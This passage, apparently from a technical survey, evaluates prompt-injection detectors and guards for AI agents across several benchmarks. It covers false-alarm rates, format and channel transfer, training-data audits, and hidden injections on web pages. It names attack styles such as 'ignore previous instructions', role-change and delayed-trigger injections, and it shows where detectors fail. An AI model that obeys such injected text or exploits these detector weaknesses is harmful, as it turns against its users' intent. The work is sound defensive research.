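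τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu appended InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names. This gave 584 injected outputs. Moving from AgentDojo to τ-bench therefore changes the tools, the format, the attacks and the position of the attack all at once, and the results cannot separate their effects. Replay also follows only the correct route through each task, so the detectors never saw the error messages and stray search results that a real agent collects.

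### Results for fifteen detectors

In the table, false alarms are the share of clean outputs flagged at each detector's default threshold. The last three columns give the detection rate when the threshold is reset for each benchmark to produce a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
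| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
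| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not reported | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
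| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai comparison of nine guardrails, used BIPIA's emails and tables and rated PIGuard effective against indirect injection. Someone choosing a detector for an agent in 2025 could easily have picked PIGuard on that basis.

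Liu measured how well rankings carry over with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of detectors on two benchmarks:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no association between them. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, detection rankings have a tau of 0.01, so about 53 pairs keep their order and 52 reverse it. Between the two agent benchmarks, tau is 0.28, so about 67 pairs keep their order and 38 reverse it. With only 15 detectors, unrelated rankings would produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in six, so the result could reflect a weak relationship or none.

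New attack wording alone made much less difference. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates and the same tools, and most of the stronger detectors did slightly better. Horizon-Labs rose from 82.2% to 87.9%, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 69.4% to 78.8%. However, two of the five templates were variants of one already used.

The AgentDojo detection figures are less precise than they look. The 585 harmless outputs in the main test are really 195 outputs, each counted once for each of three attack templates. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one or two distinct outputs to be flagged, and an unusual score on one of them can move the threshold a long way. Liu gives a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% for the Llama judge's 55.3%.

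Those 195 outputs also have no place for an attack, which may make them easier to recognise as clean. ProtectAI v2 flagged 20% of them but 30% of all 339 clean outputs, which implies that it flagged about 44% of the clean outputs that an attacker could have written to. A threshold set on the easier outputs would cause too many false alarms on free text such as emails and notes, where the detector is most needed.

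### False alarms and base rates

False-alarm rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks better than detection rates did. The detectors' rankings by how often they flag clean outputs have a Kendall's tau of 0.67, with roughly 88 pairs of detectors in the same order on both benchmarks and 17 reversed. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

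A false alarm can make the agent lose a whole tool result. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up for Prompt Guard 2 in which the software replaces each flagged response in full with a notice that data was omitted. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's clean tool outputs. By this measure, ProtectAI v2 would block 69.1% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo, and PIGuard would block 59.8%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the missing output.

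Even a 1% false-positive rate is costly for long tasks. If a task involves ten outputs and the errors are independent, the detector stops 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless tasks. Suppose also that one output in 1,000 carries an injection and that the detector catches 82% of those, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo. For every 100,000 outputs:

- 100 carry an injection, and 82 of them raise an alarm.
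- 99,900 are harmless, and 999 of them raise an alarm.
- 82 of the 1,081 alarms, or about 7.6%, are real.

A person who reviews these alarms will find about twelve false ones for every real one, and may stop reading them carefully.

False alarms are not fully independent and cluster in some tasks. If they were independent, PIGuard's 29.5% false alarm rate per output would block about 70% of AgentDojo tasks, which have about 3.5 outputs each, but Liu measured 59.8%.

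Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo at its default threshold, which is better than the rate assumed in the example. But zero alarms in 339 outputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. To show that the rate on a new connector is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 clean outputs with no alarms.

### The attacker's goal and the user's task

Detectors also differ in which attacks they miss. Liu sorted BIPIA's injections into the benchmark's five groups and set a separate 1% threshold for each detector on BIPIA. Instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of "active" code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 1% and 61% of these, respectively.

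For an agent that pays bills, it matters less if a detector misses a request to write a poem than if it misses a request to move money. AgentDojo's attacks are all requests for actions, so its detection rates are more relevant for such an agent, but they don't show whether detectors miss other kinds of request.

Most detectors read a tool output without the user's request. That seems a serious handicap, because an instruction to forward a file may be an attack during one task and part of the job during another. Liu's two judges received the user's request along with the output and were asked whether the output pushes the assistant to do anything beyond that request. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the model's first token.

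The judges caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks without being trained to detect them. The Llama judge's AgentDojo result cannot come from memorised test data, because that model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo appeared. The judges still did worse than the best dedicated detectors, and screening each output requires a pass through a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

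Liu did not run the judges without the task, so it is unclear how much of their performance comes from having it. The only direct comparison of a detector with and without the task uses Sheltron, a small classifier that can take the user's request as an extra input. On AgentDojo, adding the request raised AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut detection at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. False alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's model card does not document this use, so the classifier may not have been trained on such input. The result is weak evidence against task awareness in general, and it gives no reason to add the user's request to a detector trained without one.

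### Removing markup and keys

Some false alarms come from the markup or field names around a text, which an operator can easily strip out. Stripping HTML tables, badges and links from software README files cut PIGuard's false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6%. When Liu removed the YAML keys from AgentDojo outputs so that PIGuard read only the values, false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and detection at the default threshold stayed at about 74%.

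At 1% FPR the same change barely helped, raising PIGuard from 2.1% to 3.0% and ProtectAI v2 from 0.5% to 13.2%. Even without the keys, both detectors score too many clean outputs as high as the attacks. Cleaning the input is worth doing for a new connector, but it will not make an unsuitable detector suitable.

### What training data can explain

Liu explains these results by arguing that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The main evidence comes from PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors whose developers published enough to audit. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, for example, describes Prompt Guard 1's training data only as a mix of open-source datasets, synthetic injections and red-team data, so an auditor has no specific data to search.

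Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and documents, and found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. The 95.1% score comes only from attacks in the test half, none of which appeared in the training data, so PIGuard had not memorised the answers. But the same people wrote the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of document. The score is therefore evidence that PIGuard can detect new attacks in familiar documents, but it is little evidence of how PIGuard would perform on a new tool.

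PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool responses. Liu could therefore compare familiar and unfamiliar attacks planted in the same τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing a familiar attack and 55.8% of those containing an unfamiliar one. Having seen an attack's wording in training did not help PIGuard detect it in a new context, but only nine attacks were unfamiliar, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit.

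Liu searched five public datasets used to train Horizon-Labs, all with injections planted in documents or tool responses. None contained a BIPIA attack, an AgentDojo template or an InjecAgent instruction. Horizon-Labs still led on both agent benchmarks, which fits the explanation. Both audits were limited to exact copies, so they would have missed paraphrases or examples from a similar template.

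Two audits can identify possible sources of a score, but they cannot show that the form of the training data caused it. Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard and has a different architecture. It processes up to 2,048 tokens of each output, while PIGuard processes only 512 and so may miss an attack late in a long output. This limit is probably not the main problem, because PIGuard flagged 73% of AgentDojo's injected outputs at its default threshold and failed only when Liu limited false alarms.

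Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prismor, trained on prompt-level attacks, caught 72.2%. Liu explains Prismor's result by noting that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much as typed attacks do. That is plausible, but "form" then covers both the text around an attack and the attack's style, so almost any result could fit one or the other. A stronger test would be to train two copies of one detector on the same attacks, one copy seeing them as bare prompts and the other seeing them inside tool outputs.

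Two further studies agree with parts of Liu's account. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on planted instructions that take effect only after a later event. On short documents at a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7%, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield, a probe on a language model's activations, 13.4%. On tool outputs from AgentDojo runs, PIShield caught the most at 56.6%, followed by Prompt Guard 2 at 17.6% and PIGuard at 1.2%. PIGuard has therefore failed almost completely on AgentDojo in two studies that used different attacks.

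*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted attacks in the files, configuration and terminal output that a command-line agent reads. On a subset of cases in which attacks often succeed, classifiers built for chat safety lowered the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt lowered it to 14.3%, but also reduced utility by an amount that varied between models. Chat-safety classifiers are poorly suited to screening tool outputs, so the result is stronger evidence against reusing them for this purpose than against using detectors built for prompt injection.

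### Probes trained on better negatives

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, came closer to a controlled test by changing a detector's training data while keeping the classifier fixed. Their detectors are linear probes on the agent's own activations, which need little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. Developers usually train such probes only on attacked runs, comparing the moment after the agent reads an injection with other moments in those runs. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make outputs longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and no text, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

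Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless examples. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They then tested the probes on new tasks in familiar applications, and on two AgentDojo applications after training on the other two. The table gives medians over six open models.

| Training data | Applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks caught | Successful attacks caught |
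|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar | 59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| With matched examples | Familiar | 17% | 11% | 96% | 95% |
| Standard | New | 39% | 81% | 89% | 69% |
| With matched examples | New | 6% | 10% | 58% | 82% |

The last column counts only attacks that the agent fell for, and its threshold is set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications. The other columns use the default threshold of 0.5.

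The reduction in false alarms carried over to new applications, but detection of unformatted attacks did not. These attacks scored lower in the new applications, so more of them fell below the 0.5 threshold. A simple text classifier depended even more on its threshold. It caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications with its old threshold and 87% with one set on those applications' traffic.

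The new applications share AgentDojo's simulator, output format and attack templates, so the test uses tools absent from training but is easier than one with a new connector would be. For operators, false alarms may matter more than detection rates. At the default threshold, a conventionally trained probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs to a slower second check, while the improved probe sent 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

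*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a much harder transfer for a classifier of internal states trained on another benchmark, CAPE-Bench. On AgentDojo, the classifier caught only 7–9% of the tool calls that followed an injection, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Refitting it on 29 AgentDojo tasks raised this to 88–89%. The model's activations already contained the information, but the classifier needed examples from the new environment to detect it.

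### AlignSentinel and attention

Attention Tracker is a detector that its developers presented as independent of any dataset. It measures the share of a language model's attention that goes to the user's request rather than the data, averaged over selected attention heads (the parts of the model that decide which earlier tokens to draw on). It flags an injection when that share falls below a threshold. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that it performed close to chance on AgentDojo for most of the model families they tried, which they attribute to long, structured tool outputs. A version that learns a weight for every head did better, but it needs training data from the target domain. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, from two applications.

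*AlignSentinel* describes a classifier that also uses attention, in this case between the tool response and the user's request across all layers and heads. It chooses among three labels: an instruction that conflicts with the request, an instruction that supports it, and no instruction. The label for supporting instructions is useful for the invoice tool, because "please quote customer number 20731" is an instruction that belongs to the task.

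In one transfer test, the developers trained the classifier on four application domains, including messaging and the web, and tested it on four others, including coding and shopping. The better of its two variants missed at most 1% of conflicting instructions and wrongly flagged 0–3% of harmless responses, depending on the language model. On 100 examples from OpenPromptInjection, a separate benchmark, that variant missed at most 5% and wrongly flagged up to 6%. The other, simpler variant wrongly flagged up to 15%.

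These are strong results for unfamiliar domains, but GPT-4o wrote the agents, requests, tool responses and injections for all eight. A classifier could therefore learn features of GPT-4o's injections that also appear in the held-out domains. OpenPromptInjection avoids this problem, but it consists of standard language tasks, not agent tools. The evaluation does not include AgentDojo, where Attention Tracker failed, and gives no detection rate at a fixed 1% FPR. Like Fomin's probes, the method also needs internal values that closed models do not provide.

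### DeFuse and document length

Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse to catch the delayed instructions that the released detectors missed. It is a small text classifier that scores overlapping 15-word windows and gives the document the highest window score. They trained it on ordinary Enron emails and artificial attacks, and set the threshold to flag 5% of held-out Enron emails.

The threshold carried over well when documents were cut to 100 words. DeFuse caught every attack in four unfamiliar collections (another set of emails, web text, Wikipedia and government reports) and flagged 5.5–8.5% of their clean documents. At the documents' natural lengths, it still caught at least 99.9% of attacks, but it flagged 46.0% of clean Wikipedia documents and 83.9% of clean government reports.

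Each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window triggers with probability p, and a document has N windows with independent errors, then

```
document false-positive rate = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean windows and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of wrongly flagging a clean 2,000-word document, which has 402 windows. The average government report has 1,335 windows, compared with 38 for an Enron email. An operator can correct for this by making the threshold stricter as documents get longer, because DeFuse still ranked attacks well above clean text, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every collection. Without that correction, a threshold set on a tool that returns short records will raise too many false alarms on one that returns whole reports.

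The same attack generator supplied the training and test attacks, so the four collections show transfer to new documents but not to new attacks. When Szczepaniak and colleagues held out 30% of the generator's phrases and sentence patterns, DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. They did not test attackers who reword the condition to avoid detection.

Results on agent traffic depended heavily on the target false-alarm rate. Without a defence, 34.3% of the delayed attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. DeFuse reduced this to 3.0% at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but only to 25.8% at a target of 1%. So many harmless outputs had scores near the maximum that the usable threshold closest to the 1% target flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs and let most attacks through. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, retrained on the same kind of attack, reduced the success rate to 7.5% and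 8.1% at the 1% target, although DeFuse had beaten both on static documents.

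## The same content in a different format or channel

A harmless record from the invoice tool could reach an agent in any of these forms:

```
Northside Energy's bill is 184.20, due on 18 December 2026.
Please quote customer number 20731 with your payment.
```

```
{"payee": "Northside Energy", "amount": 184.20, "due_date": "2026-12-18",
 "note": "Please quote customer number 20731 with your payment."}
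```

```
<table><tr><th>Payee</th><td>Northside Energy</td></tr>
<tr><th>Amount</th><td>184.20</td></tr>
<tr><th>Due</th><td>2026-12-18</td></tr></table>
<p class="note">Please quote customer number 20731 with your payment.</p>
```

A person would pay the same bill from all three versions, but a text classifier receives a different sequence of tokens for each. If most of the JSON in its training data came from attacks, it may flag the second version and pass the first. Liu's comparison of benchmarks could not isolate this effect because the tools, attacks and formats changed together. Several 2026 studies change the presentation while keeping the content the same or nearly the same.

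Some guards check what a tool returns, so their input format depends on the tool. Others check the action an agent proposes, such as a payment, before the software carries it out. Their input format depends on how the agent writes its tool calls, which may stay the same when a new tool is added but change when the agent is replaced.

### Harmless prompts wrapped in JSON

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) rewrote 333 harmless prompts and 333 injections in three ways each. JSON wrapping puts the prompt inside a JSON value, as a tool's output might. Dilution surrounds it with other text, as if it were a passage in a retrieved document. Prefix mimicry adds a line resembling a system prompt before it.

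They tested seven detectors, including three they trained themselves. The F1 scores below are for held-out prompts from the benchmark's main collection. The 1,472 "hard" harmless prompts are about subjects such as security and prompt design, and the 333 harmless prompts in the reformatting test come from this set.

| Detector | F1, held-out prompts | Hard harmless prompts flagged | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
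|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.988 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.983 | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Word counts, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.966 | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 15.2% | 33.2% |

Every detector raised more false alarms on the reformatted prompts. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts wrapped in JSON, 79.6% of diluted ones and 91.8% of those with a prefix. The two detectors with the fewest false alarms also missed more than half of the injections in the ordinary test.

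The 72% false-alarm rate is not a reliable estimate for a new connector that returns JSON, because the prompts came from a set designed to provoke false alarms and none was a real tool output. The before-and-after comparison is also approximate, because the 333 prompts may be harder or easier than the full set. The study is decent evidence that a JSON wrapper makes borderline text look more like an attack, but it doesn't show how the wrapper affects ordinary text such as an invoice.

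DeBERTa made these errors despite its F1 of 0.988. Even without reformatting, it flagged 31.4% of the 872 hard prompts from public collections of chats and instructions. Shire and Kim chose those prompts by topic, without looking at any detector's score.

They also looked for a better threshold for each of the three detectors they had trained, one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of the 872 prompts. No threshold they tried between 0 and 1 met both targets in any of the five training runs per detector. At an F1 of 0.95 or more, the lowest false-alarm rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of all the hard prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, so moving the threshold between those values made little difference.

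Adding 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data cut DeBERTa's false alarm rate on prompts written in the same style from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the prompts from public collections, the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%.

Kale and Vishwanath found a similar limit when only the formatting changed. In familiar applications, their improved probes flagged 11% of harmless notices in the template used for training, but 49% in two other attack templates, where probes with standard training data flagged 92%. In new applications, the improved probes flagged 21% and the standard probes 69%. Training on harmless examples in one format therefore partly prevents false alarms in another, and a new connector may use a format that none of the examples cover.

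### One web page in several views

Different browser agents read a page as HTML, Markdown (text with light formatting marks), a screenshot, or the accessibility tree (a structured list of page elements that browsers provide for screen readers). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. The team produced every page in all four formats and used a language model to check that the injection survived in each.

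They then gave sixteen existing models the same detection prompt and 18,350 test pages in the three text views. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on separate pairs from the benchmark. The table shows selected results, with F1 first and the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 (1.4%) | 0.933 (7.4%) | 0.930 (5.8%) |
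| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 (14.3%) | 0.913 (15.1%) | 0.916 (13.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 (22.7%) | 0.901 (19.2%) | 0.907 (17.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 (4.0%) | 0.849 (3.8%) | 0.844 (4.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.800 (45.9%) | 0.795 (33.3%) | 0.832 (26.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.791 (17.3%) | 0.704 (11.4%) | 0.763 (12.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.722 (30.3%) | 0.701 (14.8%) | 0.706 (35.0%) |

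The strongest general models' results changed little between views of the same page, while those of some smaller or older models changed a lot. GPT-OSS flagged more than twice as many clean pages in the accessibility tree as in Markdown, although its F1 was almost the same.

Seventeen detectors ranked in mostly the same order on HTML as on Markdown. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.79, so about 122 of the 136 pairs of detectors kept their order. Liu found a tau of only 0.28 between two agent benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the studies used different detectors and scores, but it suggests that format alone accounts for only part of the reordering Liu observed.

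The effect also depended on the attack. In Markdown, detection fell by about 4 points for explicit "ignore previous instructions" attacks, and by 14–16 points for attacks that try to change the model's role, override its preferences or offer it supposedly available tools. An evaluation that uses only the most obvious attack wording would therefore underestimate the effect of changing the format.

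Models often caught an attack in one view and missed it in another. GPT-OSS caught 73.7% of attacks in its best view and 87.7% when a flag in any view counted. Counting a flag in any view would also combine the false alarms from all three, so GPT-OSS would flag at least 35% of clean pages, the share it flagged in the accessibility tree alone.

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on all three text views, and Chen and colleagues used training data to set a separate threshold for each. With stricter thresholds, its false-positive rates on test pages were close to 1% in every view. Judging by the published F1 scores, it then caught about 97% of attacks in HTML and about 83% in each of the other views. Separate thresholds can therefore make false-positive rates similar across formats but still leave a gap in detection, even when the detector has trained on those formats.

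Converting a page changes its length as well as its markup. Chen and colleagues cut the Markdown given to the sixteen models at 40,000 characters, so truncation may account for some missed attacks.

They also compared how models handled the same attacked page when asked to classify it and when carrying out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged the page when classifying it. They defined "following" broadly, to include partial or attempted compliance. Even so, a model's detection score is a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent reading the same text.

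### From text to images

A screenshot can contain the same words as a page's text, but a text detector can't read it, and models that accept both may perform very differently on the two. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 fell from 0.832 on its best text view to 0.787 on screenshots, while GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 0.784 to 0.375. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of BrowseSafe-Guard for screenshots, which reached an F1 of 0.933.

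Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested whether a probe trained on injections in some channels can detect them in another. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, and planted an injection at one step of each task. Different versions placed the injection in a banner on the screenshot, in the accessibility tree or in a tool's output. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish attacked steps from clean ones.

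| Channel tested | AUC, trained on that channel | AUC, trained on the other two | 95% interval for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.616–0.887 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.478–0.717 |
| Screenshot banner | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.399–0.618 |

The probe detected banners almost perfectly when trained on them (0.998), but did no better than guessing when trained only on text (0.512). The test set had 20 tasks, each with one attacked step. That is enough to show a drop this large, but the smaller differences could be chance. The main experiment also used only one model and one collection of tasks.

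The scores within each channel also have problems. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on four numbers: the position of the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. Its AUC was 1.000 on both text channels, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probe. The design guarantees this result, because the last number is zero for every clean step and positive whenever someone has inserted text. A deployed detector would have no clean version to compare against, so the classifier is a check on the experiment and not a usable defence.

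In a second check that does not rely on that number, Li and colleagues inserted harmless text of roughly the same length as the attacks. The text probes scored it higher than the attack in 70% of tasks for the accessibility tree and 85% for tool outputs. For the screenshot channel, they replaced the banner's message with gibberish of the same length. The banner probe couldn't distinguish attacks from gibberish (AUC 0.489), though it easily distinguished them from a coloured rectangle without text (0.990). Its AUC was 0.718 against banners with harmless instructions, so it may have learned something about meaning, but the test included only five such instructions.

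These probes seem mainly to have learned to detect the presence of extra text. If so, their failure to transfer between text and screenshots is unsurprising, and a probe trained with better harmless examples might do better.

### The agent's action in JSON, Python and shell

Guards that judge proposed actions usually train and test on JSON tool calls. Coding agents often write actions as code or commands instead. A payment to Northside Energy might take any of these forms:

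```
JSON:    send_money  {"recipient": "Northside Energy", "amount": 184.2}
Python:  send_money(recipient='Northside Energy', amount=184.2)
Shell:   send_money --recipient 'Northside Energy' --amount 184.2
```

In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote 1,938 agent actions from AgentDojo and AgentHarm in this way, using the same test collection as the ToolSafe study. A program produced the Python and shell versions, then parsed each one back to confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged. The user's request and the earlier history stayed the same. Because some guards give different results when run twice on the same input, the study also included placebo versions, such as the original action with an extra space at the end.

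The table shows seven of the eleven guards on AgentDojo. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the JSON version.

| Guard | Harmless actions flagged, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in detection, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
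| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guards, and the shell form raised the false alarm rates of four of them by 21 to 47 points. The two frontier models' error rates changed by no more than 3.4 points on either benchmark.

TS-Guard is the most useful case because its good results on new tools did not carry over to a new call format. Mou and colleagues had already shown that it worked well on tools absent from its training data. But when calls were written in shell form, it blocked 196 harmless AgentDojo actions that it had allowed in JSON. On ASB, the benchmark that supplied part of its training data, its false-alarm rate was 37.8 points higher in shell form than in JSON.

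StepGuard's stability is harder to explain. Its developers trained it on examples that share a context but differ in the action, which may have helped. It also receives a parsed record of the action instead of the agent's full text, but so do three of the guards whose results changed a lot. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't identify the property responsible from only five specialised guards. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron performed poorly on the original JSON actions and normally judge whole plans or histories, so their results are weaker evidence about guards designed for single actions.

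A guard may also depend on the explanation an agent gives before it acts. Removing this explanation but keeping the JSON call raised AgentDoG's false alarms on AgentDojo by 11.9 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.2. Claude improved because the explanations often repeated the injected instruction. Switching to an agent that hides its reasoning could therefore change a guard's error rate even if the tools and call format stay the same.

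### What conversion to one format can fix

One remedy for a guard trained on a single format is to convert its inputs to that format. In the Python and shell tests, a forty-line parser recovers every original JSON call, so the guard gives its original verdict. This works because each rewritten action contains a single call with its arguments written out. Agents also write scripts that contain loops or compute arguments as they run, and a simple parser can't reduce those to one known call.

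For detectors that read tool outputs, conversion mostly reduces false alarms. Liu showed this by stripping markup and YAML keys, and also by describing the input more accurately to one detector, Sheltron, which accepts a label for the source of the text. With the label "other", Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench's. With "tool_result", it flagged 10.6% and 4.4%. The more specific label did not reliably improve detection, though. At a 1% false positive rate, Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections with "tool_result" and 30.3% with "other".

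Converting content to a different format also can't help a detector make a distinction it never learned. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 scored harmless-sounding planted instructions near zero whether they stood alone, inside a document or among meaningless padding. Its score depended mainly on whether the instruction looked harmful, and changing the format doesn't affect that.

Some conversions make attacks more effective by removing evidence that the text was hidden. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other internet sources and confirmed 15,387 injections. They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving the models each page in four forms.

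| Form of the page | Injection followed | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text drops the tags, comments and styling that show an instruction was hidden from human readers, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Failed runs exaggerate the advantage of HTML and raw responses, because a model that runs out of space can't follow an injection. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below plain text. This correction is incomplete because small models were the most likely both to fail on long inputs and to follow injections. Snapshots had few failures and the same 1.1% rate, which supports the explanation that plain text does worse because it loses these cues.

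*ToolHazard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents' tool outputs, where attacks succeeded substantially more often in free-form text than in JSON or YAML. The suggested reason is that structured formats make it clearer where content begins and ends, though the comparison does not test this directly. Converting a record to prose might therefore reduce a detector's false alarms while making the agent easier to attack. An operator could give the detector a converted copy and the agent the original, but the detector would then miss any instruction that the conversion removed.

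A stricter conversion that kept only visible text would delete most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, because about 87% of them were invisible to a person viewing the page. This would not help with the invoice tool, because its JSON record has no hidden part and the supplier's note is meant to be read. Converting a tool's outputs also leaves the tool's description unchanged.

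## MCP servers and their tool descriptions

The detectors in Liu's tests checked only tool outputs, so they would have missed an instruction hidden in a tool's description. MCP has made this channel common. Its main development kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### From connection to result

MCP involves a host (the application the user works in), a client (the part of the host that talks to a server) and the server, which offers the tools. When someone adds an accounting firm's server to an agent, roughly these steps follow, most of them laid down in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools:

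1. The user or an administrator gives the host the server's address, or installs the server on their own machine.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of every tool it offers.
3. The host puts these definitions into the model's input, often in the system prompt.
4. The user asks for something and the model picks a tool. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
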